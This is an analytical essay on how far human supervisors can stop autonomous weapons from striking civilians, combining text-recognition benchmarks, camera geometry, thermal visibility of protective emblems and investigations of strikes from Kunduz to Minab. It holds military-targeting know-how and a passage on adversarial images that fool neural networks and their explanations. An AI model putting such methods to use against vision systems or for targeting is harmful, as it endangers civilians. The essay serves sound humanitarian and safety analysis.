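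| Script | Best of 14 systems, near-perfect sentences, computer fonts (Kargaran and colleagues) | 9-billion-parameter general model, exact matches, photographs (Ye and colleagues) | 46-million-parameter text reader, exact matches, photographs (Ye and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | 95% | 88% | 92% |
| Cyrillic | 89% | 69% (Russian) | 61% (Russian) |
| Arabic | 63% | 62% | 78% |
| Hebrew | 61% | not tested | not tested |
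| Thai | 81% | 39% | 72% |
| Tibetan | 81% | 17% | 89% |
| Ethiopic | 65% | not tested | not tested |
| Burmese | 32% | not tested | not tested |
| Khmer | 28% | not tested | not tested |

These scores probably understate how often software would recognise a single familiar word. Software that misreads one letter of "school" fails an exact-match test, though the word may still be recognisable. In Tibetan, the general model transcribed 17 per cent of the images exactly, but its output scored 0.74 out of 1 for similarity to the correct text. The commercial systems in the April test by Kargaran and colleagues were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better.

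But a stronger general model does not always read the local script better. For uncropped images, Ye and colleagues also report a score that combines how much of the text a system finds with how much of its output is correct. On Arabic, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 88 out of 100 and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 60. On Russian they scored 67 and 63, while the 9-billion-parameter model scored 79. An army would have to test its own software on the script used where it plans to fight.

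Some languages have little data to test with. According to *Persian Pixel* (2026), datasets for Persian are small and cover only a handful of fonts, so models overfit to particular typefaces. Persian uses the Arabic script with extra letters, so the Arabic scores are at best a rough guide to how well models read Persian. *Bharat Scene Text* (2025) calls reading street text in Indian languages "extremely underexplored" and offers 6,582 photographs in 11 of those languages and English as a start.

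These systems rarely give any warning when they fail. Averaged over the 158 scripts, the models that Kargaran and colleagues tested wrote in the wrong script 68 per cent of the time and returned nothing only 6 per cent of the time. A model shown Gujarati, for example, might answer in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. A blank answer would prompt a supervisor to look more closely, but a fluent, invented transcription gives her no reason to do so if she cannot read the script.

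### Distance, angle and house paint

A word on a vehicle is often too small to read. Tang and Shin tested how small text can get before software fails to read it. They asked volunteers to film printed objects while walking backwards, so that the researchers knew the text from the first frame and could see when the software stopped reading it correctly. Accuracy began to fall when letters were about 20 pixels high, whereas most of the same models could read clean computer-generated text down to about 5 pixels. The objects were mostly household items such as food packaging and books, and the models included GPT-6 Astra, so unusual scripts and outdated software don't explain the result.

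The distance at which letters reach 20 pixels follows from the geometry of the camera:

letter height in pixels = f × h ÷ d

Here h is the real height of the letters, d is the distance, and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. A camera with an image 1,920 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view has an f of about 1,660. Letters 30 centimetres tall are therefore 20 pixels tall in the image at 25 metres and 5 pixels tall at 100 metres. A tenfold zoom extends those distances to 250 metres and one kilometre. Letters on the side of a vehicle appear half as tall from 60 degrees above the horizontal as they do from level with the vehicle.

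CSIS reports that target recognition lets Ukrainian drones lock on from up to 2 kilometres away. At that range, without zoom, the letters in this example would be a quarter of a pixel high, so neither software nor a person looking through the same camera could read them. At 25 metres, a drone flying at 30 metres per second is less than a second from impact. With a wide lens and a fast attack, the word may become legible only when it is too late to act on it. A reconnaissance drone that circles with a zoom lens gives both software and supervisor a far better chance of reading it in time.

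More computing time can recover some of what blur removes. Tang and Shin found that step-by-step reasoning, in which a model re-examines the image before answering, substantially improves results but takes one to seven minutes per image. That may be fast enough for a building watched all afternoon, but not for a moving minibus.

Hand-painted lettering is the hardest case to judge because the main tests barely cover it. Kargaran and colleagues made a worn version of their images with missing ink, blur and slight warping. Near-perfect readings in the Latin script fell by 14 per cent for GPT-4.1 and by 20 per cent for olmOCR-2, and the absolute losses were larger in a group of scripts that includes Arabic and Cyrillic. Those images imitate old documents, and a crooked word painted on a dented door and seen from the air is probably harder to read. The only evidence on such lettering is anecdotal.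 In *Benchmarking Large and Small MLLMs* (2025), for example, one model labelled the text on a wall mural as Basque and another as possibly Hungarian.

### A minibus marked "school"

Suppose an armed drone is searching for vans that carry fighters, and a minibus comes down the road with *madrasa*, Arabic for "school", hand-painted on its side.

If the drone carries only a detector, the minibus matches the profile for a van and the drone attacks. A sharper camera would not help, because the software does not read the word on the side of the minibus. A supervisor could add a great deal of protection here if that side faces the camera and she has time to react.

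The word may save the passengers if the drone carries a vision-language model. The general model in the table read 62 per cent of the Arabic photographs exactly, but those were neatly cropped, so its success rate on a moving, dusty vehicle would probably be lower. Once the model has read the letters, it can easily translate the word. The drone's response then depends on its design. It may be programmed to spare any vehicle with such a marking, to alert a human, or to count the word as one sign among several.

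A supervisor who knows Arabic needs only a clear glimpse of an Arabic word to read it, but the software is better at using this cue than a supervisor who doesn't. An army could easily fix this by choosing supervisors who read the local script or by showing them a translation next to the image, though a wrong translation would look just as reliable as a correct one.

She may also notice things that involve no reading, such as small figures climbing down at a gate. The best evidence on this comes from *Drone-PUR* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which compared 22 general-purpose models with four people on multiple-choice questions about drone images. The newly collected images were taken from heights of 8 to 400 metres, and over 90 per cent of the relevant regions filled less than 1 per cent of the picture. When the task was to infer an activity or situation from several clues, people were right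 97 per cent of the time and the best model 79 per cent. The gap was smaller for recognising an object indicated in the question, where people scored 98 per cent and the best model 94.

A supervisor therefore has an advantage over even a good model in making sense of a scene. However, the four people tested could zoom in on the images, and nothing in the test resembled an attack in progress, so their scores are better treated as an upper limit for a supervisor watching live video.

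### Reading a word and believing it

A minibus marked *madrasa* may not be carrying children, even if a machine reads the word correctly. The owner may have bought it from a school and never repainted it, fighters may have painted the word as cover, or the army may have requisitioned a real school bus. Words can also make civilian places look military, as when a café calls itself "The Bunker" or a family jokingly paints "headquarters" on its gate.

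How much weight a marker deserves depends on who uses it:

P(fighters | "school") = P("school" | fighters) × P(fighters) ÷ P("school")

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 per cent of the minibuses on a road carry fighters, and that the word appears on 5 per cent of those minibuses and 20 per cent of civilian ones. A marked minibus then has about a 3 per cent chance of carrying fighters (0.005 ÷ 0.185). Now suppose the fighters learn that the drones spare school buses, so they paint the word on 80 per cent of their minibuses. A minibus with the same lettering now has about a 31 per cent chance of carrying fighters (0.08 ÷ 0.26).

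A vision-language model can list these possibilities if asked, but neither it nor a supervisor can tell from the picture what fighters in the district have been doing this month. The supervisor has an advantage only if someone has briefed her, or if she has watched the road long enough to know which minibus stops at the school each day. An army could give a model the same briefing. Even at 31 per cent, most marked minibuses are civilian, so the legal presumption in cases of doubt still matters. A weapon that reads the marker but discounts it because of a few known abuses could be as dangerous as one that never read it.

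### The red cross, red crescent and red crystal

The protective emblems for medical services ought to be easier for a machine to recognise than painted words, because they have fixed shapes and colours and need no translation. They include the red cross, the red crescent and the red crystal, which states adopted in 2005. The crystal is a red square frame standing on one corner on a white background. Developers could train a detector to recognise each emblem as a separate class. At the distance where 30-centimetre letters are 20 pixels tall, an emblem one metre across would span about 66 pixels.

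It is unclear whether the detectors on existing weapons have such classes, and the four 2026 benchmarks of text and drone images described above do not measure emblem recognition. The red crystal is likely to be the hardest emblem to recognize, because it appears in far fewer photographs that a model could learn from. Detectors could also confuse an emblem with a similar design. England's flag, for example, is a red cross on white, and a detector would have to tell it from the medical emblem by the length of the cross's arms.

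At night, a red and white emblem can vanish from a thermal camera's image. The camera records the heat that surfaces give off, and red and white paint on the same panel are usually at about the same temperature and give off similar amounts. An annex to Protocol I recommends painting the red part over a black primer to help infrared instruments. The primer helps mainly with near-infrared cameras, which record reflected light, and does much less for thermal ones. To make an emblem show up in a thermal image, medical units need materials that give off heat differently from their surroundings.

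A supervisor watching the thermal feed sees the same blank panel as the software. She can do better only if she has another source, such as a daylight camera or a map of hospitals. Wu and colleagues tested people and models on questions about colour and thermal pictures of the same scene, shown side by side. People answered 92 per cent of the questions correctly, and the best general model answered 69 per cent. The questions concerned ordinary objects and scenes, but the results suggest that people are still better than models at combining the two kinds of image.

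### Raised hands and white flags

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood writes that machines can reliably recognise soldiers laying down their arms and raising their hands, and that some platforms already do. His evidence does not support so strong a claim. In the supporting note, he cites two 2015 articles about South Korean sentry guns, says only that some of these systems "are claimed" to recognise several signs of surrender, and gives no test results.

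A sentry gun could plausibly recognize raised arms. Software that tracks body joints can find a person's wrists and shoulders, and checking whether the wrists are above the head is simple. The gun's camera also views people from the front, on ground its owners know well. The task is harder for a drone, because people seen from the air may be only a few pixels wide, and from directly above, an arm raised straight up almost disappears behind the head.

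Current models are poor at interpreting bodies seen from the air. Wu and colleagues tested models on which way a pedestrian was facing. The best general model was right about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A small model they trained on drone images reached 71 per cent. People averaged 96 per cent on the wider set of spatial questions that included these. These results do not directly measure whether models can recognise surrender, but a system that often cannot tell which way someone is facing may well misjudge what his arms are doing.

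A man with one arm up may be surrendering or about to throw a grenade, and a still frame may not show which, so software would have to follow his movements over several seconds. White flags are also hard to identify, because white cloth may be laundry or a bandage, and a thermal image does not show that it is white.

In 2026, ordinary commercial models can often work out what is happening in a drone photograph, so Sparrow's 2015 forecast that machines would need perhaps several decades to interpret surrender now looks too pessimistic about interpretation in general. Human Rights Watch's 2025 statement that autonomous weapons could not identify subtle cues in behaviour is also too sweeping as a claim about the technology, but it is accurate for a drone whose detector has a single class for "person". Such a detector gives much the same output whether a man's hands are on his rifle or in the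 air, so a supervisor who can see his hands may be his only protection.

### Images altered to deceive

Software can also fail on pictures that no person would misread. In the standard example, researchers changed a photograph of a school bus so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and a neural network classified it as an ostrich. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) used this older experiment in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* to argue for human control over weapons. Other researchers got a network to classify a turtle as a rifle. Another team used a cheap projector to change the light falling on a stop sign so that software read it as a 30-mph speed limit.

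A simplified version of the mathematics shows why tiny changes can do this. Suppose a network's score for "ostrich" is a weighted sum of the image's n pixel values, with weights w₁ to wₙ. An attacker who knows the weights can raise or lower each pixel by a tiny amount ε, choosing whichever direction increases the score. The total change is then

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Each change is too small to see, but the effects add up across the millions of pixel values in a large image. When the changes are very small, real networks behave enough like simple sums for the method to work.

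Amoroso and colleagues concluded that a human should act as a "fail-safe", because people do not share this weakness. Their argument holds when the supervisor can see the target. If she sees a bus on her screen labelled "armoured vehicle", she has good reason to stop the strike. She loses that advantage if her display shows only a symbol on a map. An explanation from the software may not help her either, since attackers can corrupt it too. In one experiment, researchers altered a picture of a truck so that the software still labelled it correctly but attributed its answer to the clouds behind the truck.

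Models now name most objects in ordinary drone images correctly, and a vision-language model can check whether a label fits the rest of the scene. But high scores on ordinary images are weak evidence of resistance to deliberate tampering, and the 2026 reading tests used blurred and worn pictures, not ones designed to deceive. Amoroso and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no patch existed because the weakness was inherent in deep learning. Today's detectors and vision-language models are still deep neural networks, so it would be unwise to assume the problem has gone away.

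Fighters would usually have more reason to make a tank look like a school bus than the reverse, and a machine fooled in that way spares a lawful target. They could fool a weapon that can read text without any mathematics, by painting "school" on a truck. The supervisor is a much less useful fail-safe against that trick, because she sees the same word and may believe it too.

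## Strikes on places marked as civilian: what investigations found

Fighters sometimes abuse civilian markers, but attackers have also struck places whose markers were genuine. Four such strikes since 2015 hit a hospital in Kunduz, a theatre in Mariupol, an aid convoy in Gaza and a school in Minab. People chose the target each time, and none of the weapons was autonomous. The strikes are still relevant to supervision, because in each case someone on the attacking side could have learned what the place was. A supervisor can stop such a strike only if a sign that the place is civilian appears on her screen, she understands it, she has time to act, and she has the means, authority and will to call a halt. The missing condition was not the same in all four attacks.

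### The Mariupol theatre

In March 2022 Russian forces were besieging Mariupol, a Ukrainian port, and hundreds of civilians were sheltering in its drama theatre. Shortly after 10 a.m. on 16 March, in clear weather, an air strike destroyed the building. At least three days earlier, people there had written "children" in Russian on the ground outside the front and rear entrances, in letters large enough for aircrew to see.

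The most thorough investigation is Amnesty International's *Children* (2022). Its researchers interviewed 53 people, including 28 survivors, verified 145 photographs and videos, and studied satellite images, radar data and intercepted radio traffic. They hired a physicist to model the blast. According to the accompanying press release, *Ukraine*, the damage required 400 to 800 kilograms of explosive, which fits two Russian 500-kilogram bombs. The researchers found no convincing evidence for Russia's claim that Ukrainian fighters had blown up the theatre from inside.

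Amnesty International weighed four explanations for the attack. Russian forces might have attacked the theatre knowing it was civilian, mistaken it for a military objective, attacked the area indiscriminately, or hit the theatre while aiming at something else. The last two fit the physical evidence poorly, because the theatre stood alone in a park with about 100 metres of green space around it, and the bombs landed inside the main structure. It is also hard to believe that Russian forces mistook the theatre for a military objective, since civilians came and went openly and no witness described a Ukrainian base there. Amnesty concluded that a deliberate attack on a known civilian building was the most likely explanation, and that the attack would also be a war crime under any of the other three.

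According to that account, the first three conditions were met, because the cue was visible, it was in the attackers' own language, and they had days to notice it. But they were unwilling to heed it, so a better camera or a translator would not have saved anyone.

The conclusion about intent is an inference. The researchers could not enter Mariupol, the Russian authorities did not answer their letter, and Amnesty acknowledges that it cannot establish the motive with certainty. The lettering was legible from the air, but the pilot may have flown to a set of coordinates and released his bombs without looking at it. In that case, more of the responsibility lies with the planners, who could have seen the lettering in satellite images.

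Software that recognises the word "children" would not solve this problem either, because a force willing to bomb a shelter could switch that function off.

The city council put the death toll at about 300, and the Associated Press later concluded that as many as 600 people may have died. Amnesty confirmed at least a dozen deaths and thought many more had probably gone unreported. Amnesty's figure is lower partly because hundreds of people had left by car in the two days before the strike, and most of those who stayed were in the basement and other safer parts of the building.

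### The Kunduz hospital

The American military knew about the hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, before attacking it on 3 October 2015. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran the hospital, had sent its coordinates to American and Afghan forces days earlier, and the hospital was on the US no-strike list, a register of places that forces must not attack. In the early hours of the morning, an AC-130 gunship, a large aircraft that circles its target and fires cannon from its side, shelled the main building for about half an hour, killing at least 42 people. The United States called the attack a "tragic incident" (Crootof 2026, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*).

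The crew meant to hit a government intelligence compound about 400 metres away, which Taliban fighters had reportedly seized. General John Campbell, then the US commander in Afghanistan, described the errors in November 2015, and US Central Command published a redacted investigation in April 2016. The gunship had taken off 69 minutes early, without a normal briefing or the no-strike list. Its data link then failed, so the crew could not send video or receive electronic messages. After reporting a missile, the crew moved to a wider orbit, from which the target coordinates led their sensors to an empty field. They looked for the nearest large building that roughly matched a description from Afghan troops, and chose the hospital. When the aircraft later moved closer, the same coordinates led to the correct compound, but the crew relied on the description instead.

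Staff at the crew's headquarters also had a chance to prevent the attack. About a minute before firing, the crew radioed them the hospital's coordinates. The staff had access to the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates matched an entry on it. Twelve minutes into the attack, MSF telephoned to say that its hospital was under fire. Headquarters staff took another 17 minutes to realise the mistake, and by then the gunship had stopped shooting.

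MSF said it had laid two of its flags on the roof and that the hospital was one of the few lit buildings in the city. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command when it published the investigation, replied that the building had no red cross or red crescent and that the crew could not easily see the MSF flag at night. If he was right, the first condition failed for the crew because the marker did not show up on their sensors. The lights did show up, but they did not identify the building as a hospital.

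The failure at headquarters was different. Someone there had about a minute to match coordinates heard over the radio to a line in a list. People are much worse than computers at this kind of matching. A program that compared every proposed target with the list could have raised an alarm before the first shell was fired, without needing to understand what a hospital is.

Central Command found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, and it disciplined 16 people. It concluded that nobody had intended to hit a hospital and that the attack was therefore not a war crime. MSF wanted an independent inquiry but did not get one. The published account of events therefore comes from the force responsible, though it reflects so badly on that force that deliberate invention seems unlikely.

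### The World Central Kitchen convoy

World Central Kitchen, an American charity that feeds people in disasters and wars, had cleared its movements in Gaza with the Israeli military. On the night of 1 April 2024, its staff escorted a food delivery to a warehouse and drove away in three cars, two of them armoured and marked with the charity's logo. An Israeli drone struck the cars one after another within about five minutes, killing seven aid workers.

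The Israeli military told journalists that the drone's camera could not pick out the roof logos in the dark. This is plausible if the operators were using a thermal camera, as drone crews usually do at night, because printed logos, like painted red crosses, can be invisible in thermal images. But the claim comes from the military that carried out the strike, and nobody can test it properly without the original video and the camera's specifications.

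If the logos did not show up on the feed, the first condition was not met, and a more attentive operator would not have seen them either. This problem could have been fixed in advance. Armies fit thermal panels to their own vehicles to prevent friendly fire, and aid convoys could carry something similar if the attacking force agreed on the signal and trained its crews to look for it.

However, the operators could have identified the cars from the clearance, without seeing a logo. In findings published four days after the strikes, the Israeli military concluded that the people directing them had failed to connect the cars with World Central Kitchen. They had seen a gunman on one of the aid trucks earlier, and a commander wrongly assumed that gunmen were now in the cars. The military dismissed two officers and called the strikes a serious violation of its procedures. Mark Binskin, a retired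 Australian air chief marshal whom Australia's government asked to review the case, also found mistaken identification, poor decisions and serious failures to follow procedure. He did not think the military had knowingly attacked the charity.

The operators believed that they had already identified an enemy, and this seems to have been a bigger problem than a lack of time. They could have waited. The cars were driving along a coastal road and threatening no one, and a drone that can follow three cars through successive strikes can usually follow them a little longer while someone makes a phone call.

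### The Minab school

On 28 February 2026, a school day and the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that the school lies on the border of a Revolutionary Guard compound. The school had been online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, so anyone with internet access could have found out that it was a school.

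The most extensive published inquiry is by a United Nations fact-finding mission, which reported in September 2026. Its members examined satellite images, videos and munitions, and interviewed 73 people for a report that also covers Iran's repression of protesters. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), they counted seven points of detonation across the school and the neighbouring naval base, identified the weapon as an American Tomahawk cruise missile, and concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact". Two missiles hit the school a short time apart. After the first hit the lower floor, children went upstairs, where the second hit them.

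The mission put the death toll at more than 150, including about 120 children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, gives at least 165 deaths, and Crootof gives at least 175.

A Tomahawk flies to a location that people select, normally before launch. The reporting on Minab therefore focuses on the people who put the school on a target list, with little about anyone watching as the missiles arrived. The clearest failure was that their information was old. Officers at Central Command listed the school as a target using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, according to the preliminary findings of a US military investigation. Unnamed officials described those findings to the *New York Times*, and TIME (2026) relayed them in March.

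The Decoder, summarising an investigation by the *Los Angeles Times*, later reported that the military had missed a note identifying the site as a school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. If both reports are accurate, the American military had information identifying the school, but that information did not reach the people approving the strike, and some officials who could have demanded another check chose not to. Time may also have been short, since American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

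The role of artificial intelligence is in dispute. American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, a software platform that combines intelligence and helps staff select targets. In March, former military officials and others familiar with the operation blamed people rather than AI, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Semafor. Six months later, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told the press that the causes were outdated intelligence, compressed target reviews, weakened safeguards for civilians and excessive reliance on Maven, according to IBTimes UK's *Overreliance on Palantir AI System Contributed to US Strike* (2026). Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported that September.

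These accounts can be reconciled, because software can work exactly as its makers intended while its users trust it too much. For example, an officer might assume that a person had already checked a site on the screen, when the system had copied it from an old database. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI did not necessarily create the bad intelligence but can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgment. To settle the matter, investigators would need to know which records Maven displayed, whether they included the note about the school, and who opened it. The Pentagon has not published that information.

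The military has not published any of its findings. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say that a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command has held it since. In October, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that senior officials intended to withhold it until after the elections of 3 November. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that it was still unreleased by 26 November. The statements about ignored warnings and over-reliance on Maven therefore rest on anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift blame between offices. The finding that the intelligence was outdated is firmer, because several separate accounts agree on it.

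The United Nations mission called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of recklessly launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case, and Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) is more critical. One difficulty is that an indiscriminate attack usually means one that is not aimed at a specific military objective, whereas the mission found that American forces aimed at this building. Both findings can be right only if striking a chosen building without properly checking what it is can count as indiscriminate.

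However the crime is classified, the duty to verify a target covers reasonably available information, which surely includes a school's public website. Some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing target lists with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person for review, The Decoder reports. The reviewer would still have to decide which source was right, but would at least know that they conflicted.

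### Strikes that someone called off

Well-documented cases of a person stopping a strike because of a sign, a word or local knowledge are hard to find. The Israeli military has released footage of crews abandoning strikes in Gaza after they saw children near the target, including during the fighting of May 2021. These are useful examples of people stopping an attack late, but the military chose which recordings to publish, and the crews needed no local knowledge to recognise a child.

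On 7 May 1999, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The Central Intelligence Agency had proposed the target, believing it was a Yugoslav arms-procurement office, and the military's databases still listed the embassy at its former address. George Tenet, the agency's director, told Congress that July that one intelligence officer had doubted the location and telephoned the military to say so. The officer knew something the planners did not and had days to act on it, but he had no authority to stop the attack, and his doubts never reached anyone who did.

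In 1945 Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, removed Kyoto from the list of targets for the atomic bomb. He had visited the city and understood its importance to Japanese culture and religion. When officers kept proposing it, he took the matter to President Truman, who backed him. This was a decision about which city to destroy, so it hardly counts as distinguishing civilians from lawful targets. Local knowledge did stop an attack, but Stimson had a cabinet minister's authority and weeks in which to use it, and a junior operator watching a live feed has neither.

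### Why failures dominate the record

The shortage of recorded successes is weak evidence of how often supervisors succeed. A strike that goes ahead leaves wreckage, bodies and witnesses. When an operator calls one off, the only record may be an entry in a classified log, and the people on the ground may never learn that they were in danger.

The effect on the public record can be enormous. Let s be the share of mistaken strikes that people stop, a the chance that a completed one becomes public, and b the chance that an averted one does. Then

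share of public cases that are successes = (s × b) ÷ (s × b + (1 − s) × a)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of completed mistaken strikes become public but only one in a thousand averted ones does. If people stop 90 per cent of mistaken strikes, averted strikes make up about 2 per cent of the public cases. If they stop only 10 per cent, the share is about 0.02 per cent. A reader who sees almost nothing but completed strikes therefore cannot tell whether people stop most mistaken strikes or few of them. The total number of completed mistaken strikes would help only alongside the number averted, which armed forces seldom record in a form that outsiders can use.

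The failures that become famous are not typical either. The New York Times obtained a hidden Pentagon archive on the American air war in the Middle East and used it to describe several deadly errors, including one that killed more than 120 villagers. None of those cases had led to a finding of wrongdoing. Investigators are more likely to examine strikes on schools, hospitals and foreign aid workers than a strike on an unmarked farmhouse. The record therefore overrepresents strikes on places with obvious markers and is a poor guide to how often a marker is the decisive cue.

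Investigators also differed in what evidence they had. Amnesty and the United Nations mission could interview survivors and study craters, but they could not see what the attackers had on their screens. That is the most important evidence for judging supervision, and the accused party usually controls it. The American and Israeli militaries had access to it, but they also had reason to present it favourably.

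Civil aviation faced a similar problem and began collecting reports of near misses. NASA has run a confidential reporting program for American aviation since 1976. An army could likewise log each cancelled strike, with the reason and how much time was left before the strike, and let outside reviewers study a sample. The log would need to include lawful strikes that people cancelled by mistake.

### What carries over to autonomous weapons

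In all four cases, people had to decide before anything was fired, which is closer to approval than to supervision. Approval is the stricter form of control, yet these errors still happened. Requiring a person to authorise every strike would help little if that person had an outdated record or a thermal image with no visible logo. A supervisor with the same information would do no better and would usually have less time.

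The gunship crew at Kunduz picked out the hospital themselves and kept to that choice when the coordinates pointed elsewhere. A supervisor of an autonomous weapon checks a target that software has selected, so she may find it easier to doubt because she has no earlier decision of her own to defend. Automation bias could cancel that advantage, and we can't tell from these strikes which effect is stronger.

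The theatre, the hospital and the school were fixed buildings, and planners had days or years to find out what they were. An autonomous weapon that searches an area for vehicles is more likely to produce a case like the Gaza convoy, with cars moving along a dark road, a thermal picture and only minutes to decide. Planners cannot check these targets beforehand because they do not know which vehicles will come along.

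Some protection need not depend on the supervisor. Designers could load the coordinates of hospitals, schools and cleared convoys into the weapon and program it not to strike near them, even with the radio link down. A working check like this might have prevented the Kunduz attack. At Minab, it would have worked only if someone had first corrected the database. For a convoy, the weapon would need the position of every car, updated as the cars moved.

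## Strikes after people's behaviour was misread: what investigations found

Coordinates loaded in advance can protect a hospital but not a family in an unmarked car. Observers have to judge such a car by where it goes, who is in it and what they do when it stops. American forces watched three vehicles for about three and a half hours in the Afghan province of Uruzgan in 2010, and another for eight hours in Kabul in 2021. Both times, trained observers mistook ordinary behaviour for preparations to attack, and the resulting strikes killed civilians. Neither strike involved an autonomous weapon, but the observers had far more time than most supervisors of one are likely to get.

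### The convoy in Uruzgan

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a US Special Forces team arrived with Afghan soldiers and police to search the village of Khod. Americans listening to local phone calls believed that Taliban fighters were gathering to attack. A Predator drone crew then spotted two SUVs heading towards the team, and a pickup truck later joined them. The passengers included men looking for work in Iran, students returning to university, shopkeepers going to buy stock and people with medical appointments, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, part of a study by the geographer Derek Gregory.

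The drone's crew was in Nevada, and the army captain who had to decide whether to attack was in Afghanistan. Video analysts in Florida, known as screeners, studied the same pictures as the crew and worked under a civilian contractor, the Los Angeles Times (2011) reported. The screeners had no direct line to the captain's team, so the drone crew relayed whatever the screeners noticed, Larry Lewis wrote in a report for the American research organisation CNA (2018).

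Lewis reports that the vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so that the passengers could pray, and drove away until they were about 12 kilometres from the Americans. The drone crew took the prayers as typical of Taliban about to fight, and the captain believed that the vehicles were trying to outflank him. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* reports that when the infrared camera showed cold patches on the passengers' chests, the pilot suggested that they were wrapping things in their clothes so that nobody could identify them. If a crew assumes that any weapon it cannot see is hidden, it cannot use video to establish that a man is unarmed.

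### How children became teenagers

The analysts reported children more than three hours before the strike. In the crew's transcript, the camera operator doubts that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complains that the analysts were quick to report children but not rifles. The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error* recounts that about two hours later, the crew told the ground team that the analysts saw 21 "MAMs", or military-age males, no women and "two possible children". The team asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers, and the crew said teenagers. The analysts later reduced their count to one adolescent. The soldier directing the aircraft replied that a boy of 12 or 13 with a weapon was just as dangerous.

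Each change was small, but together they removed the sign that families were travelling in the vehicles. The presence of children would have undermined the case for an attack, whereas one adolescent among 21 men could still fit a group of fighters. Village elders later said that the dead included boys aged three and four.

The crew did mention two possible children, so Lewis's statement that the ground forces did not know the analysts had reported children is slightly too strong. But the captain could not tell how confident the analysts had been at first. A direct line to them would have let him ask. It would not have fixed everything, because the analysts had missed the women. In transcript lines reproduced in *5000 dollars and one goat* (2015), on the blog Dead Wild Roses, a crew member recalls after the strike that a screener had said there were no women.

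Helicopters fired missiles at the vehicles, then rockets at the people around them. The pilots stopped when they saw brightly coloured clothing, which they associated with Afghan women. They understood this cue and were free to act on it, but it became visible only after the missiles had driven people out of the vehicles. The US military reported up to 23 killed and 12 injured, while the Los Angeles Times later reported at least 15 dead.

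Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated for the army, credited the captain with patience but found that the drone crew had reported inaccurately and had ignored or downplayed signs that the convoy was harmless (summarised in U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings*, 2010). He also found that the command posts responsible for checking the captain's assessment had failed to analyse the situation properly. Four officers received reprimands and two received milder admonishments.

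Holder (2022) argues more harshly, in *Compliance Trap*, that the participants had already decided they wanted a strike and then assembled what the rules required, by finding weapons, counting military-age males, dismissing women and children, and describing the vehicles' movements as tactical. The transcript partly supports this, since the pilot said he had hoped to make out a rifle. But the captain's conduct fits this argument poorly. At 5.31 a.m. he was warned that a gunship overhead could stay only five more minutes without a fire mission, and he let it leave (Geographical Imaginations). A strong expectation of finding the enemy would explain both the crew's remarks and the captain's patience, without anyone trying to get round the rules.

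### The aid worker in Kabul

On 26 August 2021 a bomb at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. Three days later, US forces were looking for a Toyota Corolla that intelligence linked to another attack, and they followed a white one for eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the people watching him became suspicious because he stopped at a suspected Islamic State location and a computer bag changed hands. He also loaded containers, which turned out to hold water. A drone strike killed him and nine members of his family, including seven children.

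General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, at first called the Kabul drone strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake weeks later, after two newspapers had investigated, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the case and found no violation of law. He blamed execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for existing beliefs. His report is classified, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*, so the public knows its contents mainly from his briefing.

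Long surveillance can make confirmation bias worse. In principle, each thing the viewers see should change the odds that the driver is an attacker as follows:

odds after watching = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Each r is the probability of an act if the driver were an attacker, divided by its probability if he were an aid worker. Attackers and aid workers both carry bags and make stops, so r was probably close to 1 for most of what Ahmadi did. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the viewers start with a 10 per cent chance that he is an attacker, then see ten acts with an r of exactly 1. After eight hours the chance should still be 10 per cent. But if they treat each act as 1.3 times as likely for an attacker, they will end the day about 60 per cent sure that he is one, and will wrongly believe that the hours of video support this.

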